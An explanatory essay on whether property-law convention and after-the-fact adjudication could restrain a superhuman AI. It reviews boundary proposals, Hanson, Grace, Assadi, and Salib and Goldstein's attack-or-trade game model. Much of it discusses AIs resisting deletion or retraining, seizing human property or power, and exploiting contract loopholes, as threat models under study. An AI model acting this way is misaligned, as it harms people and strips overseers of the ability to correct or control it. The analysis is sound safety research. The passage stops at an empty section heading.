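# Can convention and after-the-fact adjudication govern a superhuman optimizer?

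## How property law copes with boundaries it never fully defines

Property law determines who may use land or belongings and who must keep off them. Many of the boundaries it protects have no exact location. Courts in the United States and England, for example, have never fixed the height at which a landowner's airspace ends, or how much smoke a household must tolerate from next door. People rarely need to know, because they mostly follow a convention, a pattern of behaviour each party keeps to because it expects the others to do the same. When the convention breaks down, they can turn to after-the-fact adjudication, in which a court or similar body decides whether a past act was wrongful and what remedy follows.

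Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent serious harm from AI systems, have asked whether convention and after-the-fact adjudication could also restrain an AI far more capable than any person or court. Some of them proposed that AIs should respect the boundaries of people and other agents. Critics objected that nobody can say exactly where such boundaries lie. One reply is that the law works despite having the same difficulty.

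### Airspace, smoke and noise

Under an old common-law rule, whoever owned land owned all the air above it. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule in *United States v. Causby* (1946). The Causbys raised chickens on 2.8 acres outside Greensboro, North Carolina. From 1942, military aircraft using the nearby airport followed a glide path that passed 67 feet above their house. About 150 chickens died flying into the walls from fright, and the family gave up the business. The Court reasoned that unlimited ownership of the air would expose the operator of every transcontinental flight to countless trespass suits. But it also held that landowners must control the "immediate reaches" of the air above their land, since otherwise they couldn't put up buildings or plant trees. Flights so low and frequent that they directly interfere with the use of the land amount to taking part of it. The Court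 did not define where the immediate reaches end, writing, "We need not determine at this time what those precise limits are."

The Court demanded more precision about the one boundary in dispute. The government had in effect acquired a right to fly over this particular farm, and the justices sent the case back because the lower court had not described that right exactly. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the Causbys received $1,060 for the land and $375 for the chickens, and later disputes between owners and airports were decided case by case. A court can therefore leave the general boundary undefined and still define it for the two parties in a dispute.

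Trespass is fairly clearly defined. *Jefferson Meets Coase* (Claeys, 2007) explains that any act that directly results in a physical invasion of the land counts, even if it does no damage. Smoke, smells and noise usually fall under nuisance, which is less clearly defined. American courts have weighed the usefulness of the offending activity against the harm it does, and this doesn't produce a fixed limit in decibels.

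Lawyers distinguish rules, which fix in advance what is forbidden, from standards, such as "reasonable use", which judges give content case by case. The Federalist Society's *Developments on Drones Air Rights and Takings* describes a rule Nevada adopted in 2015, which makes it a trespass, with several exceptions, to fly a drone below 250 feet over private land without the owner's consent. English judges have kept to a standard. In *MBR Acres Limited and others -v- John Curtin* (2025), a company that breeds animals sued a protester who had flown a drone over its site at about 50 metres, and asked the High Court to bar everyone from flying drones there below 100 metres. The judge instead considered whether such a flight could interfere with the ordinary use of the land, and found that a small drone, flown briefly at the height of a 15- or 16-storey building, plainly could not.

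According to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, another English court had granted a two-year interim injunction against drones, partly because the operators were using the footage to look for ways onto the land. Neither court decided its case on height alone. Bird & Bird's *Trespass by aircraft*, which reviews English judgments from May 2023 and February 2025, found that neither gave a definitive ruling on trespass by overflight, although the previous trespass case about low-flying aircraft dated from 1978. The near absence of cases for four decades suggests that few landowners needed an answer, but it could also mean that suing cost more than a low flight was worth, so it is only weak evidence that everyone was content.

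### What convention does

David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), traced property to a convention about the stability of possession. Each person sees that it is in their interest to leave others their goods, provided the others do the same. The convention requires no promise. Hume compared it to two men rowing a boat, who fall into a common stroke without one. It develops slowly, as people learn from experience the harm that comes from breaking it.

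The philosopher David Lewis made the idea precise in *Convention* (1969). Roughly, a regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention when almost everyone follows it, almost everyone expects the others to, and each prefers to follow it as long as the others do. Some other regularity would also have worked, and all of this is common knowledge in the group. Lewis's example came from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both parties rang back, they got a busy signal, and if both waited, nobody got through. Residents settled on having the original caller ring back, though it would have worked equally well for the other person to do it.

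Property fits this account only in part, because a neighbour who quietly moves a fence gains a strip of garden, whereas nobody in Oberlin stood to gain by breaking the practice. By convention, both households can treat the old hedge as the line, whatever a surveyor would find, but the convention does not by itself remove the temptation to cross it. Hume recognised this problem and thought people needed government because they so readily prefer a small gain now to a larger one later.

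The American property scholars Thomas Merrill and Henry Smith hold that a boundary works because it has a very simple meaning, "keep out", which any stranger can grasp without knowing the owner or the use of the land. On their account, even a streaker who runs unseen across a lawn at midnight commits a trespass. *The Boundaries of Property* (Blomley, 2016) compares this account with interviews and observations on gardening in Strathcona, an old and crowded neighbourhood of Vancouver. Lots there have 25-foot frontages, and gardeners routinely extended their gardens onto public ground. The boundary's meaning could be ambiguous, and people's moral intuitions about it did not always favour exclusion.

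One densely gardened neighbourhood shows that a shared practice may cover more than where the line is, including which crossings nobody minds, though it cannot show how boundaries work everywhere. Courts depend on that extra content. Blomley quotes an earlier scholar, David Engel, who says that law needs everyday life to give meaning to words like "reasonable" and "excessive". A judge who applies a standard is therefore partly reporting the neighbours' existing convention.

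### Four supports

Vague lines do little damage among neighbours because four things are usually true of them.

A crossing is an act that enters or uses what a boundary protects without the holder's consent. Most crossings take time to become serious. A wall goes up over days or weeks, in full view of the person whose land it touches. Even the bombers over Greensboro did their harm over many flights, which gave the family time to find a lawyer.

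Neighbours also expect to deal with each other again, so bad conduct now would hurt them later. This repeat play produces much of the cooperation that outsiders credit to law. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson studied ranchers and farmers in Shasta County, California, for *Order without Law* (1991). He found that they mostly settled disputes over stray cattle by informal norms of neighbourliness, often with little idea of what the formal law was. They kept a rough mental account of favours and injuries, and gossiped about anyone who let the account run too far out of balance.

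Where that fails, courts can settle the dispute, and the loser will normally comply because an enforcer can sanction a party that refuses. This can take years. In parts of Wyoming, public and private land alternate in a checkerboard pattern, so two public squares may touch only at a corner. In 2021 four hunters stepped across such a corner without touching the adjoining ranch's ground, though their bodies passed through the air above it. The ranch's owner, Iron Bar Holdings, claimed $9 million for lost property value, according to the Colorado Lawyer's *Iron Bar Holdings, LLC v. Cape*. The Cowboy State Daily's *Corner-Crossing War Is Over* (2025) recounts that the hunters won at a criminal trial and then at each stage of the civil suit, ending with a federal appeals court in March 2025. The Supreme Court declined to take the case on October 20 of that year, according to SCOTUSblog's *Iron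 Bar Holdings, LLC v. Cape* (2025). Deciding whether the crossing was legal took four years, and the decision binds only the courts of one federal circuit. The delay was bearable because the land remained in the same condition throughout.

Finally, remedies can undo the harm or pay for it. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, with penalties for disobedience. For example, a court can order a builder to take down a wall. Damages are money that the wrongdoer pays to the injured party, such as the value of chickens that died.

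All these devices operate after somebody has acted. The alternative is prior control, which works before an act takes effect, through a permit, a technical block or an approval step. Property law uses some prior control too, such as building permits. But no official approves each walk along a boundary, and a system that tried to would cost far more than the trespasses it prevented. After-the-fact adjudication is inexpensive largely because most people never need it.

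### When a crossing does not pay

The economist Gary Becker, in "Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach" (1968), treated the decision to break a law like any other choice under risk. A deterrence condition follows from this approach: a crossing does not pay when the chance of sanction times its size exceeds the gain. With *p* for the chance, *S* for the size of the sanction and *g* for the gain, it reads

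*p* × *S* > *g*.

Suppose a homeowner would gain $2,000 by extending a garage over an unclear boundary. There is a 0.6 chance that the neighbour sues, and a suit would cost the homeowner $8,000 in damages, fees and demolition. The expected loss is 0.6 × $8,000 = $4,800, which exceeds the gain by $2,800, so a homeowner who cares only about money would not extend the garage.

The example also shows why the boundary need not be exact. With a sanction of 8,000 dollars, crossing becomes worthwhile only if the chance of sanction drops below 0.25. Doubt about the boundary could cut the builder's risk by more than half and still leave enough to deter. A standard can also deter conduct that an exact rule permits. Under Nevada's rule, a pilot who hovers at 251 feet with a long lens faces no liability under the 250-foot provision, whatever the purpose of the flight. This is a gap, an act that the law's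 wording or past application permits although it defeats the law's purpose. Under the English test, the risk rises gradually as the drone comes lower or its use becomes more intrusive, which gives a cautious pilot a reason to keep some distance but may also keep harmless pilots away.

The condition assumes that the builder has a fair idea of the odds and has 8,000 dollars to lose, since an award doesn't deter someone who cannot pay it. The size of the sanction may also depend on the builder's conduct. Under equity, the part of Anglo-American law in which judges correct abuses of formal rules, a court may treat a deliberate encroacher more harshly than one who misread a map.

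### How the question reached AI safety

The AI researcher Andrew Critch began a series of posts on boundaries in July 2022, and Chris Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) collects the main passages. Critch used "boundary" to mean an approximate causal separation between regions of physical or abstract space. Examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard and a national border. He wanted to treat boundaries as more basic than preferences to help humans and AI work well together. On this view, one can respect a bacterium by leaving its membrane intact, without asking what it wants.

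Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* (2024) puts the proposal in mathematical terms. It suggests modelling a boundary as a Markov blanket, a set of variables that screens off the inside of a system from the outside. If you know the state of the inside and the blanket, also knowing the state of the outside should not help you predict what the inside will do next. Any information the outside does add is infiltration, and high infiltration would count as piercing the boundary. But real boundaries always leak a little, since people hear their neighbours and breathe the same air. Someone still has to decide how much infiltration is too much, just as someone has to decide how much smoke a neighbour must tolerate.

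David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, included the idea in a larger safety plan, the Open Agency Architecture. Under it, people would keep a very capable AI in a box and let out only plans for limited tasks, after verifying that those plans meet safety criteria, including not violating humans' natural boundaries. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a dialogue with Lakin, Dalrymple described the ultimate goal as formalizing a few prohibitions on an AI harming people, overriding their autonomy and, in the most ambitious version, shutting them out of cooperative arrangements. The architecture is a form of prior control, so it needs a definition that a machine can check before anything happens.

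Critics questioned the definition of a membrane. One reader of Lakin's post asked whether it pierces your membrane to distract you by talking, to destroy all your food sources, or to encase your house in concrete while you are inside. Dalrymple answered that talking probably doesn't, destroying the food almost surely doesn't (food would need separate protection), and the concrete probably does. Dalrymple found persuasive advertising harder to classify and called it a weak point of the concept. Another commenter argued that no reasonably precise definition could both be useful and come close to guaranteeing safety. A narrow definition leaves easy ways to ruin a person without touching their membrane. If the definition is widened enough to rule those out, everyone's membranes overlap, ordinary life pierces them constantly, and some notion of implied consent has to settle most of what is allowed.

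That dilemma is serious for a definition meant to stand alone, but property law avoids it by relying on more than a definition, and some participants in the debate moved toward that approach. One reply to Lakin's post pointed out that society settles certain cases, such as blowing an airhorn in someone's ear, by agreeing whom to blame. A commenter on the dialogue with Dalrymple noted that culture, custom and local law already shape property boundaries, and suggested that developers could build AI systems to match the boundaries the law currently protects. The same commenter doubted that a single test could determine how much of a toxin one person may feed another, given that we all breathe carbon dioxide at each other. Critch had said that a boundary in the intended sense was more than an arbitrary constraint or social norm. The legal approach gives that up, and an AI cannot find a boundary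 that depends on local custom by measuring information flows alone.

Even if courts can handle vagueness among people, another objection remains. *A Necessary Membrane Formalism Feature* argues that closing every hole humans can find would not protect a person from a clever AI that wants to hurt them, because the AI can think of things humans cannot. A superhuman optimizer is an AI that pursues a goal by searching for effective actions better and faster than any person or institution. The four supports were all in place for actors of roughly human speed and strength, such as the neighbour with the garage.

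There are four main positions on whether convention and after-the-fact adjudication could govern a superhuman optimizer. The first holds that shared law can protect people from AIs with any goals, because both sides gain more from trade and secure possession than from conflict. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue along these lines for giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and bring claims. The second holds that judging after the fact is what stops exploiters, since a judge can condemn a manoeuvre that no rule-maker foresaw. The third, held by sceptics, is that a convention protects only those whose restraint the other parties need, and that a superior AI would leave people outside it. The fourth is that developers should build obedience to law into the AI, so that it refuses illegal acts whether or not anyone would catch it. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin,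 2026) takes a related "law-first" approach to matching an AI's behaviour to human objectives and values.

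## The case that shared law can protect people from AIs with any goals

The economist Robin Hanson's short essay "Prefer Law to Values" (2009) argued that people chiefly need powerful AIs to share with them a law that both sides accept as a way of settling disputes. Hanson thought two groups had missed this point. That year he asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would want in the future, and most wanted weak ones, easily killed and lower in status than people, with no values of their own. Around the same time, some two dozen experts at a workshop on advanced AI were willing to accept very capable robots, but mostly agreed that these must have the right values.

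Hanson asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would want a place that paid for their skills, sold good things cheaply and kept theft and violence in check. Hardly anyone would look for stupid or sickly inhabitants, or consult a survey of national values. By the same reasoning, people should want AIs that keep the peace to be as capable as possible, because capable partners are worth more. This holds as long as AIs are not vastly more capable than people. Once they are, a closer comparison is choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have little labour to sell and live on what they own, so they mostly need the locals to respect property. In an economy that AIs had made enormously rich, he thought, even a modest holding would buy people a comfortable life.

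This depends on AIs using the same law to keep the peace among themselves as they use with people. A foreign retiree's house is safe partly because the neighbours hold their own houses under the same rules. If separate rules covered foreigners, the neighbours could scrap those rules at no risk to themselves.

In his follow-up, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson responded to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned that a powerful AI with the wrong values would bring disaster. Hanson argued that people have spent millennia developing trade, contract, law and treaties to deal with strangers. To use these tools, the parties have to know what behaviour to expect from each other and be able to translate each other's language, but they don't need to share values. Different tastes can even help, since a rich neighbour who prefers mountains won't outbid you for a house by the sea. Hanson granted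 that war and theft still happen. He recommended mixing AIs and people, so that many natural alliances include both, and minimizing formal differences in how institutions treat them.

### Why robbing people might not pay

Hanson had said little about why AIs would keep obeying the law once they could break it safely. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, tried to explain why they would, starting with the case for theft. A powerful AI seems to gain by taking a person's property whenever the property's value to the AI, minus the cost of seizing it, exceeds the value of what the person would produce with it. If a farm is worth 100 to an AI, seizing it costs 10, and the farmer would produce goods worth 60, then theft beats leaving the farmer alone by 30, and the margin grows as AIs get better at farming.

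Grace replied that this calculation describes one AI dealing with one person. In a large society, law works because the members commit in advance to side with whoever is under attack, so anyone strong enough to rob the weak still faces a stronger coalition. Two of the forces that hold such a coalition together don't depend on kindness. First, a would-be robber has to recruit a majority of the agents who punish robbery. The robber risks exposure with each possible ally it approaches, and the ally risks punishment for keeping quiet. Second, a successful robbery sets a precedent, so those who took part must worry that a later majority will rob them.

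The second force can be strong even when people own very little, because AIs then have less to gain by taking it. Suppose AIs own 90 percent of the world's wealth and people own 10 percent. If the AIs seized everything people have, a typical AI's wealth would grow by a ninth. If the precedent then gave that AI more than a one-in-ten chance of losing everything, its expected wealth would be lower than before the seizure. If people owned only 1 percent, anything more than a one-in-a-hundred chance would be enough.

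Grace recognised that other things also hold human societies together, such as compassion, which AIs might lack. To separate the effect of law from these, she suggested looking at people whom most others wouldn't mind robbing, including criminals and hated minorities. She conjectured that the law usually left them much better off than they would have been without it, but she had not looked into the history extensively.

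Her argument also depends on power being spread out. An AI stronger than everyone else combined would have no coalition to fear, and three AIs that together matched the rest of the world could plot far more easily than millions could. But a large population of strong AIs could protect even people who had no power. Grace thought the main danger in that case was an obvious dividing line in society. If every AI regarded robbing people as a special case that would never extend to AIs, no AI would fear the precedent, and AIs could keep a convention that leaves people out. She therefore preferred a great variety of AIs and human-AI mixtures, and thought it would be terrible to give AIs and people separate legal systems.

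Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* (last revised in January 2026) develops a similar argument at length. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily win the war that followed. Assadi attributes their restraint partly to affection, but mostly to the economic ruin that would follow if nobody could trust property rights any more. People would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing. In Russia between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation and requisitioned crops, with such bad results that Lenin retreated from these policies within a few years.

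Neither example isolates the fear of being next. Americans have many reasons to leave Alaska alone, and Russia was fighting a civil war. The Bolsheviks were also taking from people whose work the economy depended on, whereas AIs that had stopped needing human labour would not be. Assadi claims that this last difference doesn't matter. Secure property is a focal point, much like the conventions Lewis described. It would protect even people who lived entirely on their investments, because an attack on them would still weaken the property rights that AIs relied on.

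The argument covers AIs with very strange goals. An AI that wanted only paperclips could earn money, invest it and buy paperclips, and it would compare how many it expected to get that way with how many it expected from a risky revolt. Assadi makes an exception for goals that require harming people, such as a serial killer's, so even the strongest version of this view doesn't quite cover AIs with any goals whatsoever.

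Assadi considers three other focal points that AIs might settle on. Property rights might survive only for a single AI that had suddenly outgrown civilization and had no other AI to worry about. That would probably take a runaway process in which AI software improved itself. Assadi gives this a 5 to 10 percent chance, because past progress also needed growing supplies of chips and data, which a sudden runaway would have to do without. Assadi calls the estimates behind that figure extremely noisy. Part of the case for a gradual transition was that AIs at the time still struggled with chores like booking flights, and such evidence goes out of date quickly.

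AIs might also coordinate so well that they no longer need property rights among themselves. Assadi answers that even perfectly rational parties fail to agree when they can't verify each other's private information or bind their future selves. AIs might jointly build another AI to enforce their agreements, but one of the builders could hide a back door in it.

Finally, AIs might reserve property for AIs. Assadi argues that denying AIs rights makes this more likely, citing slave revolts that ended in massacres of free people. Assadi's clearest historical case of total expropriation that benefited the takers is Tasmania, where British settlers in the 19th century met a small, long-isolated population with no authorities to negotiate with. Assadi infers that people would be in most danger if a separate and very powerful society of AIs met human society suddenly, and in less danger if AIs developed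 gradually inside organizations that mix people and AIs.

### Why each side would attack first

Grace and Assadi rely on AIs' fear of one another. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein rely instead on what AIs and people can gain from each other. They model the relationship as a two-player game between AIs and humanity. The AIs have goals that partly conflict with human ones, can predict what others will do and plan around it, and have enough power that neither side could be sure of winning a fight.

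Under present law, an AI is its developer's property. If an AI shares 40 percent of its developer's goals, the developer would do better with a replacement that shares 80 percent, so it has a strong reason to delete or retrain the first AI. Either would stop that AI from achieving its own goals, which gives it a reason to resist. If it did resist, the police and courts would side with the developer.

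Each player can attack or ignore the other. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. For the AI, it means anything that would stop people from pursuing their goals. Both have reason to make an attack's effects permanent, since an opponent who recovers can strike back. The table gives Salib and Goldstein's payoffs, with the AI's payoff first in each cell.

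| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to people. So both attack and get 2,000 in total, although they could have had 6,000 by ignoring each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

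Only the order of the payoffs matters, and it reflects four assumptions: a successful attacker gains resources, attacks destroy some resources, attacking is better than being attacked, and a war between two attackers destroys more than a one-sided attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

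Threatening punishment would not deter an AI that expects to be deleted however it behaves. It has nothing left to lose, so the size of any further sanction in the deterrence condition is effectively zero.

### Why a right not to be harmed changes little

The law could instead give AIs something to lose by making it illegal to delete them or alter their goals without their consent. People could still make an AI work for them nearly all the time. In Salib and Goldstein's model of such a law, when people exploit an AI that doesn't fight back, it gets 1,500 instead of nothing, and they get 3,500 instead of 5,000. This produces a limited peace, because the AI does better by obeying (1,500) than by fighting (1,000), and people do better by exploiting it (3,500) than by ignoring it (3,000).

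It is fragile, though. Suppose the right transfers *x* to the AI, and people could get *T* from a defenceless AI without the right. The AI obeys only if *x* is more than 1,000. People go on exploiting it only if *T* − *x* is more than 3,000, and if they stopped, the AI would gain by attacking them. Both conditions can hold only if *T* is more than 4,000. Salib and Goldstein show that when the 5,000 in the original table becomes 3,999, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma but no right of this kind can bring peace.

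The promise is also hard to believe. Whatever the AI gains under such a right, people lose, so the AI has reason to expect that people will eventually revoke the right. If AIs are getting stronger each year, people also have an incentive to attack while they still can. An AI that foresees this is in the same position as in the original game.

### How small trades make peace pay

Ordinary trade contains a small prisoner's dilemma. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an honest exchange gives the buyer and seller a payoff of 3 each, compared with 1 each if they don't trade. A buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5 and leaves the seller with nothing, and a seller who takes the money and keeps the goods does equally well. Each expects to be cheated, so they don't trade. If a court will enforce the contract, a cheat has to pay damages and legal costs, and both sides end up with 2. Each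 side then does better by honoring the contract, getting 3 rather than 2 if the other side honors it and 2 rather than 1 if the other side doesn't.

People and AIs can't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach no court would be left to hear the case. But they can make ordinary bargains. People might give an AI computing time for whatever odd purpose it has, in exchange for a new vaccine. If the people failed to deliver, a court could still enforce the bargain.

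Contract rights alone would be worth little to an AI. Without property rights, anyone could take what it had earned. Without the right to sue over deliberate damage, people could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose a package of contract rights, property rights and basic tort rights, which allow claims for wrongful harm. Corporations, which are also powerful and have goals of their own, already have all of these rights.

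In episode 44 of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Salib whether reputation could serve the same purpose without formal law. Salib agreed that reputation matters a lot, but thought that much of its effect depends on law. Apple could hardly do business if anyone with its passwords could lawfully empty its bank accounts. Communities that manage without law, like the ranchers of Shasta County, tend to be small and tight-knit.

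A single trade earns each side only 3, compared with 5,000 for an attack. But an attack can happen only once, while trade can be repeated, and after 1,667 rounds of trade each side has earned 5,001. Salib and Goldstein then replace the original game with the one below, which again lists the AI's payoff first.

| | People attack | People keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
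| **AI keeps trading** | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Neither side now gains by attacking a partner who will keep trading. The one large conflict has become a long series of small dealings, each of which an ordinary court can handle. The prospect of future dealings restrains both sides, as it does neighbours, even if they have nothing in common except a use for each other's goods.

However, if either side expects an attack, its best response is still to attack, so war remains possible. Salib and Goldstein think law helps here even if it doesn't change the payoffs, because granting AIs rights shows them that people intend to trade. The signal is believable when people give something up to send it, as they would by granting rights to AIs still too weak to demand them.

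As evidence that trade prevents violence, Salib and Goldstein cite research on Indian cities, where a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims is associated with less religious conflict today. They also cite a randomized trial in which Israelis given a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A review of the literature on war found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. This is decent support for the idea that trade reduces violence among human groups, but none of these groups was likely to reach a point where it needed nothing the other could offer.

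### How long the relationship must last

In this model, peace depends on future trade. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of giving later gains less weight, and write that including it would generally just increase the number of rounds required. That is right only if the discount is small. Suppose each round carries a chance *q* that the relationship ends for some unrelated reason. Trade worth 3 a round then has an expected total value of 3/*q*, so if *q* is 0.0006 or higher, the total cannot exceed 5,000 no matter how many rounds are possible.

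The payoffs are illustrative, so that threshold isn't a forecast. In general, the gain from one round of trade must exceed *q* times the prize for attacking. Larger trades make this condition easier to meet, but it becomes harder to meet if the AI expects that it will soon have no use for people.

The condition also has to hold throughout the relationship, however much both sides have already earned. In a three-round example in Salib and Goldstein's appendix, peaceful trade yields 4 a round, or 12 in total, and a surprise attack yields 10. The attacker's total is 10 no matter when it attacks. If it could instead trade for two rounds, keep the 8 it had earned and then gain 10 by attacking, it would end with 18. Only the prospect of future trade can restrain a player that keeps its past gains, and there is none in the last round. Salib and Goldstein accept that lasting cooperation requires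 a game with no fixed number of rounds.

### How much power the AI can have

Salib and Goldstein divide AIs into three groups by power. People can reliably control low-power AIs, so these pose little danger with or without rights. High-power AIs could reliably defeat humanity, and giving them rights would not change that. They write that if the first candidates for rights turn out to be this strong, "We are dead either way." They propose rights for moderate-power AIs, a broad range centred roughly on human ability. When Filan suggested that a side which knew it would win is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, Salib agreed but added that a victory can destroy too much to be worth having.

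They illustrate what fighting destroys with a war that would eliminate 20 percent of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both do better under any peaceful division that gives each more than 40 percent. The same arithmetic applies when the sides are unequal. If the AI had a 95 percent chance of winning, it would expect 76 percent from the war and people would expect 4 percent. A peaceful deal would still be possible, but it might leave people with little more than 4 percent. If the AI could win without destroying anything, there would be no deal that both sides preferred to war.

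A superhuman optimizer need not be a high-power AI in this sense. It could be far better than any person at research or planning and still depend on factories that a war would ruin. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI would have to be extraordinarily strong to ignore the losses a conflict would bring, because it would have to win using few resources and before people could destroy what it wanted. Even then, it might prefer to keep people around as trading partners.

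### Whether people would still have anything to sell

If people had nothing to offer AIs, repeated trade between them would end, and with it the reason for peace. Salib and Goldstein expect that AIs will eventually do every valuable task more efficiently than people, but they argue that people would still have something to offer because of comparative advantage. You can gain by buying a service from someone who is worse at it than you are, if your own time is worth more elsewhere.

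They give the example of a lawyer, Alice, who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant, Betty, needs a full hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty because doing the taxes herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI that wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better, to keep its own capacity free for finding primes.

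Alice is short of time, but an AI can copy itself, so it is more likely to be short of chips or energy. These two shortages would give it different incentives. People can live without advanced chips, so an AI short of chips could gain by leaving some work to people and giving them energy or medicine in return. But people need energy to live. An AI short of energy would use less of it by doing the work itself, and Salib and Goldstein concede that it would then have an incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve. They add that a very capable AI might remove this shortage, for example by helping to build fusion reactors.

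For trade to last, the AI must therefore remain short of something that human workers don't use up, and must always have a better use for the next unit of it. Under those conditions, greater intelligence doesn't end the trade and may increase its value. The theory can't settle whether the conditions will hold, because that depends on future technology. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. Hanson's *Seek Peace, Not Values* notes that when cars replaced horses, most horses could not earn enough to cover their keep.

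Hanson's remedy was for people to own property as well as sell labour, and Assadi names the reliance on human labour as a main difference from Salib and Goldstein. But if human labour loses its value, people's safety depends on AIs fearing that they would be treated the same way next, which requires many AIs that need protection from one another. Salib and Goldstein treat AIs as a single player and think this may be realistic, since the first human-level AI could exist as millions of copies with identical goals. Such copies would have little to fear from each other, so if human labour also became worthless, neither argument would show that people would be safe.

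### What rights might make worse

An AI with rights can grow rich, and it could spend the money on weapons or on improving itself. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal could replace a war people might have won with a later one they would certainly lose. This would require a moderate-power AI to use its rights to become a high-power one that no longer feared war or gained from trade. They judge this less likely than the benefit, because in their model a moderate-power AI without rights attacks anyway. That comparison depends heavily on whether the prisoner's dilemma correctly describes the world without rights. If people could instead keep such an AI under control for years, granting it rights would give up more than the model accounts for.

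Under this proposal, AIs would have duties as well as rights. The law could forbid them to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve their own abilities without human oversight, and it could require them to report how they use their computing power. An AI with property has something to lose, so fines and trading bans would begin to work. Penalties would have to depend on how much a breach had helped the AI escape control, because the breach might not yet have harmed anyone. All of this would work only if an enforcer could still penalize the AI.

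They would withhold some rights altogether. A right to self-improvement could suddenly upset the balance of power, and a broad right to privacy would let AIs hide new abilities. With a right to reproduce, AIs could soon outnumber people by orders of magnitude, because copying an AI is so easy.

They also suggest ways to strengthen the human side. People could prepare a way to cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, which would hurt AIs more than people. Even an unreliable way to shut AIs down would help, because AIs would expect to lose more by attacking. Workers could train for whatever jobs AIs would pay for, although Salib and Goldstein worry that such jobs might last years instead of decades.

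They would rather grant AIs rights too early than too late. They want those rights in place before AIs reach moderate power, but concede that it will probably be hard to tell when that is about to happen.

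## The case that judging after the fact is what stops exploiters

In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI agrees to supply a vaccine in return for computing time. Such an AI might deliver a vaccine that meets every specification in the contract but protects nobody. A longer contract would close that gap, but a superhuman optimizer could then search for another. On one view, the best protection against such an actor is a judge who rules after the act, under a standard broad enough to cover manoeuvres that nobody had thought of.

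The property scholar Henry Smith gives the fullest statement of this view in *Equity as Meta-Law* (2021). He writes about how equity corrects abuses of formal rules by people and firms. He mentions AI only briefly, noting that self-driving cars might obey traffic controls to the letter and still defeat the controls' purpose. Applying his argument to a superhuman optimizer therefore extends it beyond the cases he discusses.

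### Why a fixed text favours the evader

Smith defines opportunism as undesirable behaviour that lawmakers can't define, detect and deter at a reasonable cost with rules written in advance. It is often technically legal. The opportunist uses a rule to get a benefit that the rule's makers never intended, and usually harms other people more than the opportunist gains. Fraud is easier to deal with because lawmakers can define it beforehand and set a penalty heavy enough to make up for a low chance of catching it. They can't do this for an opportunistic act that nobody has described yet.

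Writing more rules may not help, since a clear list also shows evaders what remains allowed. Smith compares this to plugging nine holes out of ten, which can be as useless as plugging none because evaders will use the tenth. Tax law faces this problem constantly, and courts supplement the formal rules with doctrines that let them judge a transaction by its substance rather than its form. For example, they may treat several steps as a single transaction.

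A judge who rules afterwards doesn't have to foresee the opportunist's manoeuvre. The judge can look at one finished act, see whom it hurt, and ask whether it served the purpose of the rule. The opportunist can't be sure beforehand where the limit lies. Ayotte, Friedman and Smith (2013), in *A Safety Valve Model of Equity as Anti-Opportunism*, see this uncertainty as useful because opportunists profit from knowing more about the law than others do, and vagueness removes part of that advantage. It would remove less of the advantage from an AI that could predict the ruling.

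### How judges override a formal right

For centuries England had separate courts of law and equity. The law courts applied general rules, and people who could not get justice there petitioned the Lord Chancellor. If a lender accepted repayment and promised not to sue, but the borrower neglected to have the debt formally cancelled, the lender could collect twice under the rules. The Chancellor left the rules unchanged but ordered the lender not to sue, or not to enforce a judgment already won. A lender who disobeyed was in contempt of court and risked a fine or jail.

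Equity therefore acts on the person. *An Economic Analysis of Law Versus Equity* (Smith, 2010) describes a 1459 case in which a creditor who had already been paid passed the debtor's note on to an innocent buyer. The court held the creditor in contempt, which gave him a reason to reimburse the debtor. It left the buyer's claim intact, so people who bought such notes could go on trusting them.

Smith describes equity as law about law and compares it to a temperature control, which measures the temperature of a system and acts on it from outside. The rest of the system runs without reference to the control. Ordinary rules likewise work without reference to equity, while a judge in equity starts from the result those rules produce. In *Dudley v. Dudley* (1705), an heir invoked a technicality that would have delayed a widow's share of her husband's land for ninety-nine years, and the Chancellor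 stopped him from using it.

Judges in equity review a transaction for fairness only when they see a warning sign. Smith discusses three: a breach of a clear custom, bad faith (including knowledge of someone else's right or mistake), and a hardship far out of proportion to the benefit. A warning sign often puts the burden of justification on the party who gains from the suspicious result, and allows the judge to consider fairness more directly than usual, but it doesn't decide the case. Custom matters because a shared practice lets a judge recognise misconduct that no written rule forbids.

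### The builder who knows where the line is

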